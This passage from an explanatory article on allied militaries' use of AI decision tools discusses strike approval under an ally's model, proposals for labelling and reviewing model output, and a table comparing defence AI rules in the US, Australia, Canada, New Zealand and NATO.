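An article in The Cove describes a harder case, in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's model has recommended. The commander has to ask a legal adviser whether they are following the ally's standard or Australia's. The article claims that in practice Australian commanders follow whichever standard the ally has built into the tool, but it gives no figures for how often this happens. An analyst with a day to write a report has more time to ask questions, but may know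 just as little about how the ally's tool works.

Some of the article's proposals for targeting would suit intelligence reports. Each time staff presented a recommendation, they would name the model and state its confidence score and any doubts about the data. They would also flag output from an ally's tool or a recently updated model. The flag wouldn't stop a strike, and would mainly lead to more documentation and a later review. That review would come too late for a report like the one on the Chinese ship. The article also proposes that a second person approve high-risk recommendations, which would be more useful if that person could see the original evidence.

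Secrecy may stop an ally from sharing its intercepts or revealing which model it used, and the receiving officer then has to rely on the sender's check. The sender could still say who checked the decisive claim, when, and against what type of source. American classification rules may also change what allies can see. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon ordered a pilot in October 2026 of AI tools that help classify documents, with a first version due within 180 days. If such a tool classified a report too highly, an ally might lose access to the evidence it needed to check a claim.

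The table compares what the public documents require. "Not stated" doesn't rule out an internal requirement.

| Rules | Uses covered | Disclosure | Who checks the output | Testing | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, 2024 | Generative AI across the Army | Should label | The user should | Developers should test in a controlled setting | The user, for products and decisions |
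| US Instruction 5400.19, 2025 | Public affairs only | Must, if AI created central content | Reviewers set out in a plan | Before use, then monitoring | Department personnel |
| Australia, 2026 | Nearly all defence AI | Not stated | Depends on the controls the Accountable Officer chooses | In proportion to risk | Accountable Officer; each official for their own part |
| Canada, 2025 | Copilot, unclassified data | Not stated | Staff; an expert for translations | Not stated | Not stated |
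| New Zealand forces, 2025 | Copilot Chat, up to RESTRICTED | Must declare | A person, before sharing | Security assessment; no accuracy test stated | Not stated |
| New Zealand ministry, April 2025 | Trials with non-sensitive information | Must label | Staff; a Deputy Secretary approves use | Robust testing of new tools | Accountable people, not named |
| NATO principles, revised 2024 | Allied and NATO defence AI | Not stated | People using judgement and care | Within defined uses | People, not machines |
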